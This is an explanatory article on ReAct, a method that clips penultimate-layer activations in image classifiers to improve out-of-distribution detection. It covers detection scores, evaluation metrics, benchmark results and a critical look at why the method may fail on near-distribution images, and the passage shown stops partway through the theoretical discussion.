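# Activation clipping (ReAct) for out-of-distribution detection, and why it can fail on near-distribution images

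## How a classifier can be used to detect unfamiliar images

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection means recognising when an input falls outside what a trained machine-learning model learned to handle. An image classifier sorts images into a fixed list of classes, and an OOD image shows none of the classes in the classifier's training data. An in-distribution (ID) image shows one of those classes and is the kind of image the classifier was trained on. Detection matters when a wrong label can lead to a wrong action. A driving system or medical scanner that flags an unfamiliar image can hand the decision to a person or fall back on a cautious default.

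Sun, Guo and Li (2021) proposed ReAct, a method for detecting unfamiliar images that caps unusually large values inside a trained classifier before computing its confidence. It requires no retraining. The name is short for "rectified activations", and the method is unrelated to the language model prompting technique also called ReAct. It sharply reduced detection errors on the paper's four test sets, but it often helps little on images that closely resemble the training classes, and with some networks it does worse on them than the simplest baseline. Understanding why requires knowing what a classifier computes before it assigns a label, and how researchers use those numbers to judge whether an image is familiar.

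### From an image to a class label

A neural network processes an image in layers, each of which turns the numbers from the layer before into new ones. The last vector before the final layer holds the penultimate activations, also called features, written h. ResNet-50, the network in the main experiment of Sun and colleagues, produces 2,048 of them for each image, and none is negative, because an earlier step replaces every negative value with zero. The final layer then computes one raw score, or logit, for each class k. It multiplies every activation by a weight, adds up the products and adds a constant:

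zₖ = wₖ · h + bₖ

The softmax function converts the logits into probabilities:

pₖ = exp(zₖ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

The sum in the denominator includes only the training classes, so their probabilities always add up to 1. ImageNet-1K, the training set in most of this research, has about 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 classes. A classifier trained on it has no output for "none of these", so when it is shown a donut, it still divides all the probability among the 1,000 classes and labels the image with the most probable one, often "bagel".

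A classifier rarely spreads probability evenly across the classes for an unfamiliar image, because the exponential magnifies small gaps between logits. A class whose logit is 3 higher than another's gets about 20 times the probability. In *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits, and the top probability averaged 91%.

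### Three scores computed from the logits

A detector gives each image a score, higher for images judged familiar, and accepts the image as in-distribution (ID) if the score reaches a cutoff. Developers can set the cutoff with ID images alone, usually so that 95% of them pass. This is useful because nobody can list in advance everything a camera might capture. Three such scores can be computed from only the logits of an ordinary trained classifier.

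The maximum softmax probability (MSP) is the baseline that Hendrycks and Gimpel introduced:

MSP = maxₖ pₖ

They found that the top probability is a poor measure of confidence taken alone, as the noise experiment shows, but that it still tends to be lower on OOD images than on ID images. It has a particular weakness when the classes are many and similar. Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues (2019), in *Scaling Out-of-Distribution Detection for Real-World Settings*, pointed out that ImageNet-1K has numerous classes that look much alike, so a perfectly familiar photograph can split its probability among several of them. Its MSP then drops because the exact class is hard to settle, and the detector takes it for an OOD image. They proposed skipping the softmax and using the largest logit directly:

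Maximum logit = maxₖ zₖ

The energy score uses all the logits, though the largest ones dominate it:

Energy score = log Σₖ exp(zₖ)

Liu, Owens and colleagues introduced it as a detection score in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection* (2020). They define "energy" as the negative of this quantity, so it is lower for familiar images, and flip the sign before applying a cutoff. With the sign used above, a higher score means a more familiar image.

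A toy classifier shows how the three differ. It has two penultimate activations and three classes, with weights (1, 1) for sea lion, (1, −2) for bagel and (1, −3) for mushroom. The constants are zero. Suppose a photograph of a sea lion produces the activations (4, 1), and a photograph of something else produces (1, 1).

| | Sea lion | Unfamiliar image |
|---|---|---|
| Penultimate activations | 4, 1 | 1, 1 |
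| Logits (sea lion, bagel, mushroom) | 5, 2, 1 | 2, −1, −2 |
| MSP | 0.936 | 0.936 |
| Maximum logit | 5 | 2 |
| Energy score | 5.07 | 2.07 |

For the sea lion, the exponentials of the logits are 148.4, 7.4 and 2.7, which add up to 158.5. The MSP is 148.4 / 158.5 = 0.936 and the energy score is log 158.5 = 5.07. The unfamiliar image has the same MSP, because the first activation adds the same amount to every logit and the softmax depends only on the gaps between logits. The maximum logit and the energy score still differ between the two images. Liu and colleagues showed that the logarithm of the MSP equals the maximum logit minus the energy score. Both terms tend to be higher for familiar images, so subtracting one from the other removes much of the difference between familiar and unfamiliar images.

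With real images, too, a classifier can give a familiar and an unfamiliar image similar top probabilities but different energy scores. Liu and colleagues give the example of a classifier trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. It assigned a top probability of 1.0 to a CIFAR-10 test image and 0.99 to a photograph of a house number, but the energy scores were 11.19 and 7.11.

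Wang, Vaze and Han (2024) suggest in *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* that the maximum logit and the energy score do comparatively well in their tests because both depend on the overall size of the activations, and unfamiliar images tend to produce smaller ones. This dependence also causes errors when an unfamiliar image produces large activations. If one produced the activations (6, 1) in the toy classifier, its energy score would be 7.07, and the detector would rank it as more familiar than the sea lion. ReAct's cap on large activations is meant to reduce such errors.

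### How researchers measure a detector

To test a detector, researchers compare its scores on a set of ID images with its scores on a set of OOD images. AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that a random ID image scores higher than a random OOD image, with ties counting half. Guessing gives 50% and perfect separation gives 100%. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. In the experiment with digits and noise, MSP reached an AUROC of 90% even though the noise averaged 91% confidence, because the real digits mostly scored even higher.

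FPR95 (the false positive rate at a true positive rate of 95%) is the share of OOD images that a detector accepts when its cutoff is set to accept 95% of ID images. Lower values are better. Random guessing gives an FPR95 of 95% because it accepts ID and OOD images at the same rate.

The two measures can disagree badly. Suppose that two detectors each rank the same ten images, five ID and five OOD, from the highest score to the lowest:

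| Detector | Ranking, highest score first | AUROC | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | ID, ID, ID, ID, OOD, OOD, OOD, OOD, OOD, ID | 80% | 100% |
| B | OOD, ID, ID, ID, ID, ID, OOD, OOD, OOD, OOD | 80% | 20% |

Five ID and five OOD images make 25 pairs of one ID and one OOD image. Both detectors score the ID image higher in 20 of these pairs, so each has an AUROC of 80%. FPR95 requires accepting at least 95% of the ID images, which here means all five. Detector A ranks four ID images above all the OOD images but the fifth below them, so accepting all five also accepts every OOD image. Its FPR95 is 100%, which is no better than guessing. Detector B ranks one OOD image above all the ID images and the other four below them, so its FPR95 is 20%.

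In a full-sized test, the lowest-scoring 5% of ID images have the same effect as the single stray image for detector A. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023), a widely used benchmark, tests ImageNet classifiers on 45,000 ID images, so about 2,250 fall below a cutoff that passes 95%. An FPR95 close to 95% means that the scores fail at the low end of the range, but the rest of the ranking may still be informative. For example, *In or Out?* (Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein, 2023) applied ReAct to a ResNet-50 and found an average FPR95 of 97.4% across 64 OOD classes, slightly worse than guessing, but an average AUROC of 64.6%.

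False positive rates can't be compared directly between papers that define the "positive" class differently. Zhang and colleagues count OOD images as positive, while Sun and colleagues count ID images. The choice doesn't affect AUROC, but it changes the false positive rate. With OOD as positive, the false positive rate is the share of ID images rejected at the cutoff that catches 95% of OOD images. In the ten-image example, the two detectors would swap results, with 20% for A and 100% for B.

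Huang and Li (2021), in *MOS*, trained classifiers on subsets of ImageNet-1K and found that the FPR95 of MSP rose from 17.34% with 50 classes to 76.94% with 1,000. This fits the argument about look-alike classes, though having more classes also gives an OOD image more ways to resemble one of them. Hendrycks and colleagues found that replacing MSP with the maximum logit raised average AUROC only from 90.08% to 90.22% for CIFAR-10, but from 76.0% to 85.8% for a classifier of 365 kinds of scene. Shijo, Yoshihama and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Adaptive Top-K Logits Integration*, still use the maximum logit as the baseline to improve on for ImageNet-1K.

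On CIFAR-10, Liu and colleagues found that the energy score lowered the average FPR95 over six OOD sets from 51.04% with MSP to 33.01%. The results were mixed on one of the six, photographs of textures, where FPR95 improved from 59.28% to 52.79% but AUROC worsened from 88.50% to 85.22%.

### What makes an image unfamiliar

An image can differ from the training images in what it shows or in how it looks. Semantic shift is a change in the classes. For example, a sharp photograph of a Galápagos fur seal is a semantic shift from ImageNet-1K, which has a class for sea lions but none for fur seals. Covariate shift is a change in the look or source of an image that leaves its class the same, such as blur in a photograph of a dog. Wang, Vaze and Han express the distinction using P(X), the distribution of images, and P(C|X), the probability of a class C given an image X. Covariate shift changes P(X)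 but not P(C|X), while semantic shift changes P(C|X) but not P(X).

For ReAct, OOD detection means detecting semantic shift, a change in what the images show rather than in how they look. A blurred dog is still a dog, and a good classifier should label it as one. Bitterwolf and colleagues use a strict criterion, counting an image as OOD only if no object from a training class appears anywhere in it, including the background. However, test sets seldom isolate semantic shift. Wang, Vaze and Han note that the scene photographs in Places differ from ImageNet-1K in both their classes and their general look. A detector may do well on such a set partly because of the change in look.

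OOD images are called near-OOD if they closely resemble the training images and far-OOD if they plainly differ from them. For an ImageNet-1K classifier, the fur seal is near-OOD, and so is a donut, because it resembles the bagels in the training images. A close-up of a woven or striped surface is far-OOD. Even very good detectors can fail on near-OOD images. The best combination of network and score that Bitterwolf and colleagues tested did not use ReAct. At the cutoff that accepts 95% of ID images, it also accepted 98% of the fur seals.

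The distinction between near-OOD and far-OOD images is partly a matter of convention. For CIFAR-10, Zhang and colleagues divided the test sets by content, counting other small pictures of objects as near and digits, textures and scenes as far. They found no clear way to do this for ImageNet-1K, which has 1,000 varied classes, so they grouped its test sets by how difficult they were for existing detectors. Detectors are therefore expected to do worse on the near-OOD sets for ImageNet-1K, because those sets were labeled near for being harder. This grouping does not settle whether ReAct's performance drops more than MSP's on the same sets.

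Seven test sets recur in the research on ReAct, all of them for classifiers trained on ImageNet-1K:

| Test set | Images | What they show | Group in OpenOOD v1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| iNaturalist | 10,000 | Plants of 110 species | Far-OOD |
| SUN | 10,000 | 50 kinds of natural scene, such as forests and icebergs | Not included |
| Places | 10,000 | 50 kinds of scene, from a different collection | Not included |
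| Textures | 5,640 | Surfaces and objects with 47 kinds of pattern | Far-OOD |
| OpenImage-O | 17,632 | Varied photographs from the website Flickr | Far-OOD |
| SSB-hard | 49,000 | 980 classes from the larger ImageNet-21K, chosen for their closeness to ImageNet-1K classes | Near-OOD |
| NINCO | 5,879 | 64 classes of animals, plants, food and objects | Near-OOD |

The standard benchmark for ReAct consists of the versions of iNaturalist, SUN, Places and Textures that Huang and Li assembled and Sun and colleagues then used. For the first three, Huang and Li picked categories whose names do not appear in ImageNet-1K and drew images from them at random. They included all of Textures. In *ViM*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2022) built OpenImage-O by inspecting images one at a time, without starting from a list of categories.

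SSB-hard is part of the Semantic Shift Benchmark, whose designers measured how close two classes are by their distance in WordNet, a database that arranges English words by meaning. Classes that are close in WordNet may not look alike. Bitterwolf and colleagues built NINCO (short for "No ImageNet Class Objects") and checked every image by hand, because several older datasets contain many images that show an ImageNet-1K class. SSB-hard and NINCO have since become the usual pair of near-OOD datasets. For example, *Multi-Method Ensemble for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) uses both.

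## What ReAct does and how well it did at first

ReAct changes an ordinary energy-score detector in one way, by capping the penultimate-layer activations before the final layer turns them into logits. Sun and colleagues designed it after noticing that OOD images often push some of ResNet-50's activations far above their usual level for ID images. These large values can inflate the energy score.

### The method step by step

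A developer first prepares the detector, using only ID images:

1. Run ID images through the trained network and record their penultimate activations.
2. Set the clipping threshold c so that p percent of the recorded activations fall below it. Sun and colleagues used p = 90, which gave c = 1.00 for ResNet-50.
3. Score ID images with clipping switched on, and set the cutoff so that 95% of them pass.

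The detector then handles each new image as follows:

4. Compute the penultimate activations as usual, and replace each activation hᵢ by min(hᵢ, c). Values up to c stay as they are, and larger ones become c.
5. Compute the logits from the clipped activations, with the final layer's original weights and constants.
6. Compute the energy score from these logits, and accept the image as ID if the score reaches the cutoff.

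With h̄ for the clipped activations, the whole score is:

ReAct score = log Σₖ exp(wₖ · h̄ + bₖ)

If c is infinite, nothing is clipped and the result is the ordinary energy score. The same cap applies to every image, so clipping also lowers some activations in ID images. When c is the 90th percentile of ID activations, a tenth of them lie above it, or about 205 of the 2,048 in an average ID image. The cutoff that separates ID from OOD images therefore has to be set using clipped scores.

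ReAct needs no retraining because it doesn't change the network's weights. It adds only a clipping threshold, c, which a developer can set from the recorded activations. In *Source code for pytorch_ood.detector.react*, from the open-source detector library pytorch-ood, the scoring function has four lines, which run the network up to the chosen layer, clip the result, run the rest of the network and compute the score. The library's developers mark the usual fitting step "Not required". Their default threshold is 1.0, the value Sun and colleagues found for ResNet-50, so users with another network need to supply their own.

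Choosing the percentile p requires a stand-in for unfamiliar images. Sun and colleagues used images of random noise and chose whichever of seven percentiles worked best on them.

Clipping can also change which class has the largest logit. When Sun and colleagues used the clipped activations to label images as well, ResNet-50's accuracy on ImageNet-1K fell from 75.08% to 73.75%. A developer can avoid this loss by using the clipped activations to decide whether to accept an image and the original ones to label it. This requires a second pass through the final layer, which for ResNet-50 takes about two million multiplications, a tiny part of the network's computation.

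### An example with two images

Suppose a network has four penultimate activations and c = 1. It has a single class, whose logit is the sum of the first two activations. With only one class, the energy score equals the logit.

| | Familiar image | Unfamiliar image |
|---|---|---|
| Activations | 0.9, 0.8, 0.2, 0.1 | 0.2, 3.0, 0.1, 0.3 |
| Score without clipping | 0.9 + 0.8 = 1.7 | 0.2 + 3.0 = 3.2 |
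| Activations after clipping | 0.9, 0.8, 0.2, 0.1 | 0.2, 1.0, 0.1, 0.3 |
| Score with clipping | 0.9 + 0.8 = 1.7 | 0.2 + 1.0 = 1.2 |

Without clipping, the unfamiliar image scores higher, only because of one activation of 3.0. Any cutoff that accepts the familiar image would also accept the unfamiliar one. Clipping leaves the familiar image's score at 1.7 and lowers the unfamiliar image's to 1.2, so a cutoff of 1.5 separates them.

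The example is favourable because the familiar image has no activation above 1. Clipping would lower the score of another familiar image, with activations (0.3, 1.6, 0.2, 0.1), from 1.9 to 1.3, and the same cutoff would reject it. Clipping therefore helps only if OOD images tend to lose more of their score than ID images. Sun and colleagues offer a statistical argument that they do.

### Results on ImageNet-1K

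In the main experiment, Sun and colleagues tested the detector with a ResNet-50 already trained on ImageNet-1K. They used the four OOD sets of the standard benchmark and resized all images to 224 by 224 pixels. They repeated the test with MobileNet-v2, a smaller network suited to phones, again clipping at the 90th percentile. In each cell below, the first number is for the plain energy score and the second is for the same score with ReAct.

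| Test set | ResNet-50, FPR95 (%) | ResNet-50, AUROC (%) | MobileNet-v2, FPR95 (%) | MobileNet-v2, AUROC (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| iNaturalist | 55.72 → 20.38 | 89.95 → 96.22 | 59.50 → 42.40 | 88.91 → 91.53 |
| SUN | 59.26 → 24.20 | 85.89 → 94.20 | 62.65 → 47.69 | 84.50 → 88.16 |
| Places | 64.92 → 33.85 | 82.86 → 91.58 | 69.37 → 51.56 | 81.19 → 86.64 |
| Textures | 53.72 → 47.30 | 85.99 → 89.80 | 58.05 → 38.42 | 85.03 → 91.53 |
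| Average | 58.41 → 31.43 | 86.17 → 92.95 | 62.39 → 45.02 | 84.91 → 89.47 |

On ResNet-50, ReAct cut the average FPR95 by almost half. The plain energy score accepted about 5,570 of the 10,000 plant photographs from iNaturalist as in-distribution, while ReAct accepted about 2,040. MSP had an average FPR95 of 66.95% on the same network. Even with ReAct, the detector accepted nearly a third of the OOD images on average.

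Sun and colleagues describe the improvement as 25.05%, meaning percentage points. They measured it against ODIN, the best earlier method in their comparison, which had an FPR95 of 56.48%. ODIN, which Liang, Li and Srikant published in 2018, is a variant of MSP that slightly alters the image and divides the logits by a constant before applying the softmax. On MobileNet-v2, ODIN did considerably better than the plain energy score, with an FPR95 of 54.20%, so ReAct's lead over ODIN was only 9.18 points.

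On ResNet-50, ReAct lowered the FPR95 on Textures by only 6.42 points, compared with more than 30 on each of the other three sets. Textures was the easiest of the four sets for the energy score but the hardest for ReAct, which still accepted almost half of its images. The images alone cannot explain this, because Textures improved the most on MobileNet-v2.

In *Catalyst*, Hassan, Ngo and colleagues (2026) reran ReAct on the four sets and found much the same pattern. They used both of these networks and added two more, the smaller ResNet-34 and DenseNet-121, which has a different architecture. The table shows how many percentage points ReAct took off the energy score's FPR95.

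| Network | Tested by | iNaturalist | SUN | Places | Textures | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Sun and colleagues | 35.3 | 35.1 | 31.1 | 6.4 | 27.0 |
| ResNet-50 | Hassan and colleagues | 34.2 | 34.6 | 32.1 | 6.0 | 26.7 |
| ResNet-34 | Hassan and colleagues | 30.5 | 32.4 | 28.3 | 8.7 | 25.0 |
| MobileNet-v2 | Sun and colleagues | 17.1 | 15.0 | 17.8 | 19.6 | 17.4 |
| MobileNet-v2 | Hassan and colleagues | 12.3 | 6.9 | 6.4 | 14.3 | 10.0 |
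| DenseNet-121 | Hassan and colleagues | 18.8 | 11.5 | 9.8 | 18.8 | 14.7 |

The ResNet-50 result replicated almost exactly, with an average FPR95 of 30.77% after clipping, but the gain on MobileNet-v2 shrank from 17 points to 10. The two ResNets improved greatly on plants and scenes but little on textures. The other two networks improved less overall, and Textures was among the sets where they improved most. ReAct lowered the FPR95 in all 24 comparisons.

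ReAct no longer has the best results on these sets. In tests by Hassan and colleagues, a later activation-shaping method called SCALE reached an average FPR95 of 21.89% on ResNet-50.

### Clipping at other layers

Sun and colleagues also tried clipping activations at earlier layers. ResNet-50 has four main blocks of layers, and the penultimate activations come from the last. Clipping after the first, second and third blocks gave average FPR95s of 84.83%, 76.25% and 63.87% respectively, all worse than the plain energy score's 58.41%. Only clipping after the last block improved on the plain energy score, and they found the same on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes.

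Their explanation is that early layers respond to simple features such as edges, which familiar and unfamiliar images share, so both produce similar activations there. Features tied to particular kinds of object appear only in the later layers. Their activation plots fit this account, since ID and OOD images are much harder to tell apart in the early blocks.

### Adding ReAct to other scores

Clipping changes the logits, so it can be combined with any score that depends on them. Sun and colleagues tried it with MSP, the energy score and ODIN on ImageNet-1K and the two CIFAR datasets. The table gives the average FPR95, in percent, without and with ReAct.

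| Score | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet-1K (ResNet-50) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 56.71 → 53.81 | 80.72 → 75.45 | 66.95 → 58.28 |
| Energy score | 35.60 → 32.91 | 71.93 → 59.61 | 58.41 → 31.43 |
| ODIN | 31.10 → 28.81 | 66.21 → 59.91 | 56.48 → 44.10 |

All nine averages improved, and the average AUROC also rose in all nine cases. On ImageNet-1K, the energy score improved by 27 points, ODIN by 12 and MSP by only 9. MSP probably improved less because it depends only on the gaps between logits. If clipping lowers all the logits of an unfamiliar image by a similar amount, the energy score drops but MSP barely changes.

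Sun and colleagues recommend the energy score as the best score to use with ReAct, partly because it has no settings of its own to tune. Their results support this clearly on ImageNet-1K but less so on the smaller datasets. On CIFAR-100, the energy score and ODIN performed nearly equally well with ReAct. On CIFAR-10, ODIN without ReAct had a lower FPR95 than the energy score with ReAct, although the energy score with ReAct had the highest AUROC, at 94.27%.

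### Smaller gains on CIFAR-10, larger ones on CIFAR-100

For the CIFAR experiments, Sun and colleagues trained a ResNet-18, a smaller network with 512 penultimate activations, and again set c at the 90th percentile. They tested it on six OOD sets: house numbers (SVHN), Textures, Places365 and three collections of scenes (LSUN-Crop, LSUN-Resize and iSUN). With the energy score, ReAct raised the average AUROC from 93.57% to 94.27% on CIFAR-10 and from 82.82% to 87.48% on CIFAR-100.

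ReAct had less room to improve on CIFAR-10 because the energy score already did fairly well there, but its relative gain was also small. It removed about 8% of the false acceptances on CIFAR-10, 17% on CIFAR-100 and 46% on ImageNet-1K with ResNet-50. The relative gain grew with the number of classes, but the network and test sets also changed between CIFAR and ImageNet-1K, so these experiments cannot show that the number of classes was the cause.

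The averages also hide sets on which ReAct did harm. These are the FPR95 values for the energy score, without and with ReAct, in percent:

| Test set | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 54.41 → 49.77 | 81.74 → 70.81 |
| Textures | 55.23 → 47.96 | 85.87 → 59.15 |
| iSUN | 27.52 → 20.84 | 73.36 → 51.89 |
| LSUN-Resize | 23.45 → 17.94 | 73.57 → 54.47 |
| Places365 | 42.77 → 43.97 | 82.23 → 81.33 |
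| LSUN-Crop | 10.19 → 16.99 | 34.78 → 39.99 |

With clipping, detection got worse on LSUN-Crop for both CIFAR classifiers and hardly changed on Places365. LSUN-Crop was already the easiest set for the plain energy score, so it had the least room for improvement. Textures, where ReAct did worst on ResNet-50, improved the most for both CIFAR classifiers.

One of the sets on which ReAct improved detection, LSUN-Resize, is a doubtful test. Zhang and colleagues left it out of their benchmark because its images contain visible artifacts that make detection trivial. Without it, ReAct's average gain is still 2.1 points on CIFAR-10 (down from 2.7) and 11.0 points on CIFAR-100 (down from 12.3).

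Replications on CIFAR disagree. Hassan and colleagues tested their own ResNet-18 on the same six sets and found gains at least as large as the original ones. The average FPR95 fell from 35.50% to 29.76% on CIFAR-10 and from 70.21% to 57.76% on CIFAR-100. Zhang and colleagues tested a ResNet-18 on four far-OOD sets (Textures, Places365, SVHN and handwritten digits) and averaged the results over three training runs. Adding ReAct to the energy score lowered the average AUROC from 91.21% to 90.42% on CIFAR-10, a change no larger than the variation between runs, and raised it only from 79.77% to 80.39% on CIFAR-100. They conclude that ReAct is extremely powerful on ImageNet but less competitive on CIFAR.

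### The four ImageNet test sets

The strongest evidence for ReAct in 2021 therefore came from ImageNet-1K, and it depends on what the four test sets contain. Huang and Li chose them for variety and did not look for images that a classifier would easily confuse with its training classes. SSB-hard, a later test set, was designed to contain such images.

The four datasets are also less varied than they appear. SUN and Places each contribute 50 scene categories, and 38 category names appear in both, including badlands, rice paddy and iceberg. Natural scenery therefore counts twice in every average. Treating SUN and Places as one dataset would change the ResNet-50 result little, with ReAct still lowering the average FPR95 from 57.2% to 32.2%.

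Researchers disagree about how easy these sets are. Zhang and colleagues count iNaturalist and Textures as far-OOD and observe that most OOD sets in the literature belong in that group. Hassan and colleagues defend the older benchmark, calling SUN and Places difficult. The 2021 figures partly support this, since Places was the hardest of the four for the plain energy score on both networks. But a set can be hard for one detector without containing near-copies of the training classes, and none of the four was assembled to test whether a detector can distinguish very similar classes, such as sea lions and fur seals.

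## The argument for clipping, premise by premise

The results on the standard benchmark show that clipping can work, but they do not explain why, or on which images it should. For that, Sun and colleagues offer an argument in four steps:

1. OOD images produce penultimate activations that vary more from unit to unit than those of ID images, with a skew towards high values. (A unit is one position in the activation vector.)
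2. A cap set on ID data therefore removes more from OOD activations than from ID activations, on average.
3. The final layer passes this larger loss on to the logits.
4. The gap between ID and OOD scores therefore widens, which makes it easier for a cutoff to separate them.

Observations support the claim about the skew, a statistical model supports the claim about the cap, and a short proof supports the claim about the logits. The wider gap is supposed to follow from these three claims.

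### Uneven activations in OOD images

Sun and colleagues ran ImageNet-1K images and the plant photographs from iNaturalist through ResNet-50, and calculated the mean and standard deviation of each unit's activation over each dataset. On ID images, all units had nearly the same mean. On the plants, the means differed widely and some units had sharp peaks. The means were positively skewed on the plants and on SUN, Places and Textures, with far more units well above the median than well below it. Images of random noise had a similar effect.

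Sun and colleagues treat the skew as an assumption that anyone can check. They do not explain what about networks or images causes it. They observed the skew on the same four datasets they used to test ReAct with ImageNet-1K classifiers, and the argument applies to a new kind of OOD image only if the skew appears there too. Sun's doctoral thesis, *Detecting and Learning Out-of-Distribution Data in the Open world* (2023), repeats the argument and still assumes the skew.

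Part of the contrast may come from what the datasets contain. ImageNet-1K is so varied that a unit responding strongly to dogs and weakly to everything else has an ordinary mean activation. On a set of plants alone, units that respond to leaves or petals would have high means even if no single photograph produced an unusually large activation. ID photographs of daisies alone might show similar peaks, so a comparison with a narrow group of ID classes would help distinguish the two explanations.

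*Ranked Activation Shift for Post-Hoc Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Guglielmo and Masana, 2026) avoids this problem by sorting each image's activations by size before averaging. The largest activation in an OOD image is then compared with the largest in an ID image, whichever units produced them. On a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet-1K, the largest activations were stronger in OOD images for all five OOD sets tested. On ResNet-18 networks trained on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-200 (a 200-class subset of ImageNet-1K), they were weaker in OOD images. Guglielmo and Masana suggest that the pattern depends more on the network than on the dataset.

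So the observation behind ReAct holds for the network on which it was made, but not for unfamiliar images in general. ReAct's results in the same tests follow the pattern only loosely. With the energy score, it raised average AUROC from 84.03% to 87.15% on the ResNet-50 and lowered it from 90.00% to 89.31% on CIFAR-10, as expected from the argument. But it also brought small gains on CIFAR-100 (80.15% to 80.52%) and ImageNet-200 (87.51% to 88.13%), which the argument does not explain, because OOD images had weaker top activations there than in-distribution images.

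### BatchNorm as a possible cause

Sun and colleagues suggest that the high activations come from batch normalisation (BatchNorm), a step in many image networks that keeps each unit's values in a standard range. During training, the network estimates the mean and variance of each unit's values over the ID images. Once trained, it uses these fixed statistics to transform every new value x:

BatchNorm(x) = γ · (x − ID mean) / √(ID variance) + β

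The network learns γ and β, which set the spread and the mean of the output. (The full formula also adds a tiny constant to the variance to avoid dividing by zero.)

Suppose a unit's values have a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 0.5 on ID images, and that γ and β are both 0.5. The output on ID images then has a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5. If the unit's values average 4 on a set of OOD images, the output averages 0.5 × (4 − 2) / 0.5 + 0.5 = 2.5, five times the normal level. If they average 1 instead, the output averages −0.5, and a later step replaces negative values with zero. This step limits how far the output can fall but not how far it can rise, which may be one reason for the skew towards high values.

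To test the idea, Sun and colleagues re-estimated the mean and variance on a batch of OOD images and used these statistics when the network processed OOD images. The activations became nearly even across units, like those of ID images. They call this detector an oracle, because it needs a batch of images already known to be OOD. These are the AUROC values on ResNet-50, in percent:

| Test set | Energy score | With ReAct | Oracle with OOD statistics |
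|---|---|---|---|
| iNaturalist | 89.95 | 96.22 | 99.59 |
| SUN | 85.89 | 94.20 | 99.09 |
| Places | 82.86 | 91.58 | 98.32 |
| Textures | 85.99 | 89.80 | 91.43 |
| Average | 86.17 | 92.95 | 97.11 |

(In the paper, the SUN and Places headings for this experiment appear to be swapped. The table above matches them to the main results.)

On average, ReAct achieves about three fifths of the oracle's improvement, working on one image at a time. The experiment shows that changing the statistics is enough to remove the uneven pattern and greatly improve detection. It is weaker evidence that the ID statistics caused the pattern, because normalising any group of images by its own mean and variance moves each unit back towards its usual output, whatever made the group different.

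The oracle also processes ID and OOD images differently before scoring them, so some of its success may come from having the ID and OOD labels. *Unsupervised Out-of-Distribution Detection with Batch Normalization* (2019) describes a related effect in generative models, which estimate how probable an input is. When such a model computes its BatchNorm statistics from the current batch, its estimate for each image depends on the other images. It can then detect batches of OOD images that other generative models miss, using information that is unavailable to a detector that processes one image at a time.

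Sun and colleagues call the oracle an upper bound on ReAct's performance, but their experiment does not establish a limit for single-image detectors in general. In Guglielmo and Masana's tests, a method that compares an image with its nearest ID neighbours reached an AUROC of 97.09% on Textures with a ResNet-50, well above the oracle's 91.43%.

BatchNorm cannot be the only cause, since Sun and colleagues also found uneven activations in networks trained without it. Sun's thesis calls BatchNorm only "one plausible explanation". Sun and colleagues also cite a 2019 result by Hein and colleagues, who showed that networks which replace negative values with zero can produce arbitrarily high activations on inputs far from the training data. We can infer little from that result about images close to the training data.

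### How much the cap removes

Sun and colleagues model ID and OOD activations with bell curves to show that clipping reduces OOD activations more. They model an ID activation as a rectified Gaussian, which is a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, except that zero replaces any negative value.

For OOD activations, *ReAct: Out-of-distribution Detection with Rectified Activations* starts from the idea that each unit has its own average on OOD images, with individual activations scattered around it. Because the averages are skewed, the activations of all units taken together are skewed too. The paper models them with an epsilon-skew-normal distribution, which joins two half bell curves of different widths at μ. The lower half has a width of (1 + ε)σ and the upper half (1 − ε)σ, so a negative ε skews the distribution towards high values. With ε = −0.4, the upper half is 1.4σ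 wide and contains 70% of the values. The model again sets negative values to zero.

Clipping removes h − c from an activation h above the threshold c, and nothing from the rest. The average amounts removed are:

ID loss = σ φ(t) − (c − μ) [1 − Φ(t)], with t = (c − μ) / σ

OOD loss = (1 − ε)² σ φ(u) − (1 − ε)(c − μ) [1 − Φ(u)], with u = (c − μ) / ((1 − ε)σ)

φ(t) is the height of the standard normal curve at t, and Φ(t) is the area under the curve to the left of t. If ε is 0 and the spreads are equal, the two formulas agree.

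Sun and colleagues plot the loss for μ = 0.5 and c = 1 over a range of skews and spreads. The values below are new calculations from their formulas. With σ = 0.5, the ID case has t = 1, so the loss is 0.5 × 0.2420 − 0.5 × 0.1587 = 0.042. For OOD activations with ε = −0.4, u is 0.714 and the loss is 1.96 × 0.5 × 0.3091 − 1.4 × 0.5 × 0.2375 = 0.137. In the last two rows of the table, the spread or the centre changes instead of the skew.

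| Activations | μ | σ | ε | Mean before clipping | Loss | Mean after clipping |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ID | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.542 | 0.042 | 0.500 |
| OOD, strong skew | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.4 | 0.823 | 0.137 | 0.686 |
| OOD, slight skew | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.05 | 0.574 | 0.050 | 0.524 |
| OOD, wider spread | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0 | 0.598 | 0.098 | 0.500 |
| OOD, lower centre | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.384 | 0.018 | 0.366 |

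Clipping reduces OOD activations more than three times as much as ID activations when the skew is strong, but only a little more (0.050 versus 0.042) when it is slight. Under this model, clipping should therefore do little for OOD images whose activations resemble those of ID images, as we might expect for near-OOD images.

The argument does not require skew, because a wider spread alone more than doubles the loss. Sun and colleagues count both skew and a wider spread as typical of OOD images. Mondal, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *An Information-Theoretic Framework for Feature Construction in Out-of-Distribution Detection*, reach clipping without assuming skew. They searched for the reshaping of a single activation that best separates ID from OOD values while discarding as much irrelevant information as possible. For two bell curves of equal width and different means, the best shape depended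 on how much weight they chose to give to discarding information. With a heavy weight, it levelled off at high values, much as ReAct does, but with a light one it turned downwards, so that a very high activation counted for less than a moderate one.

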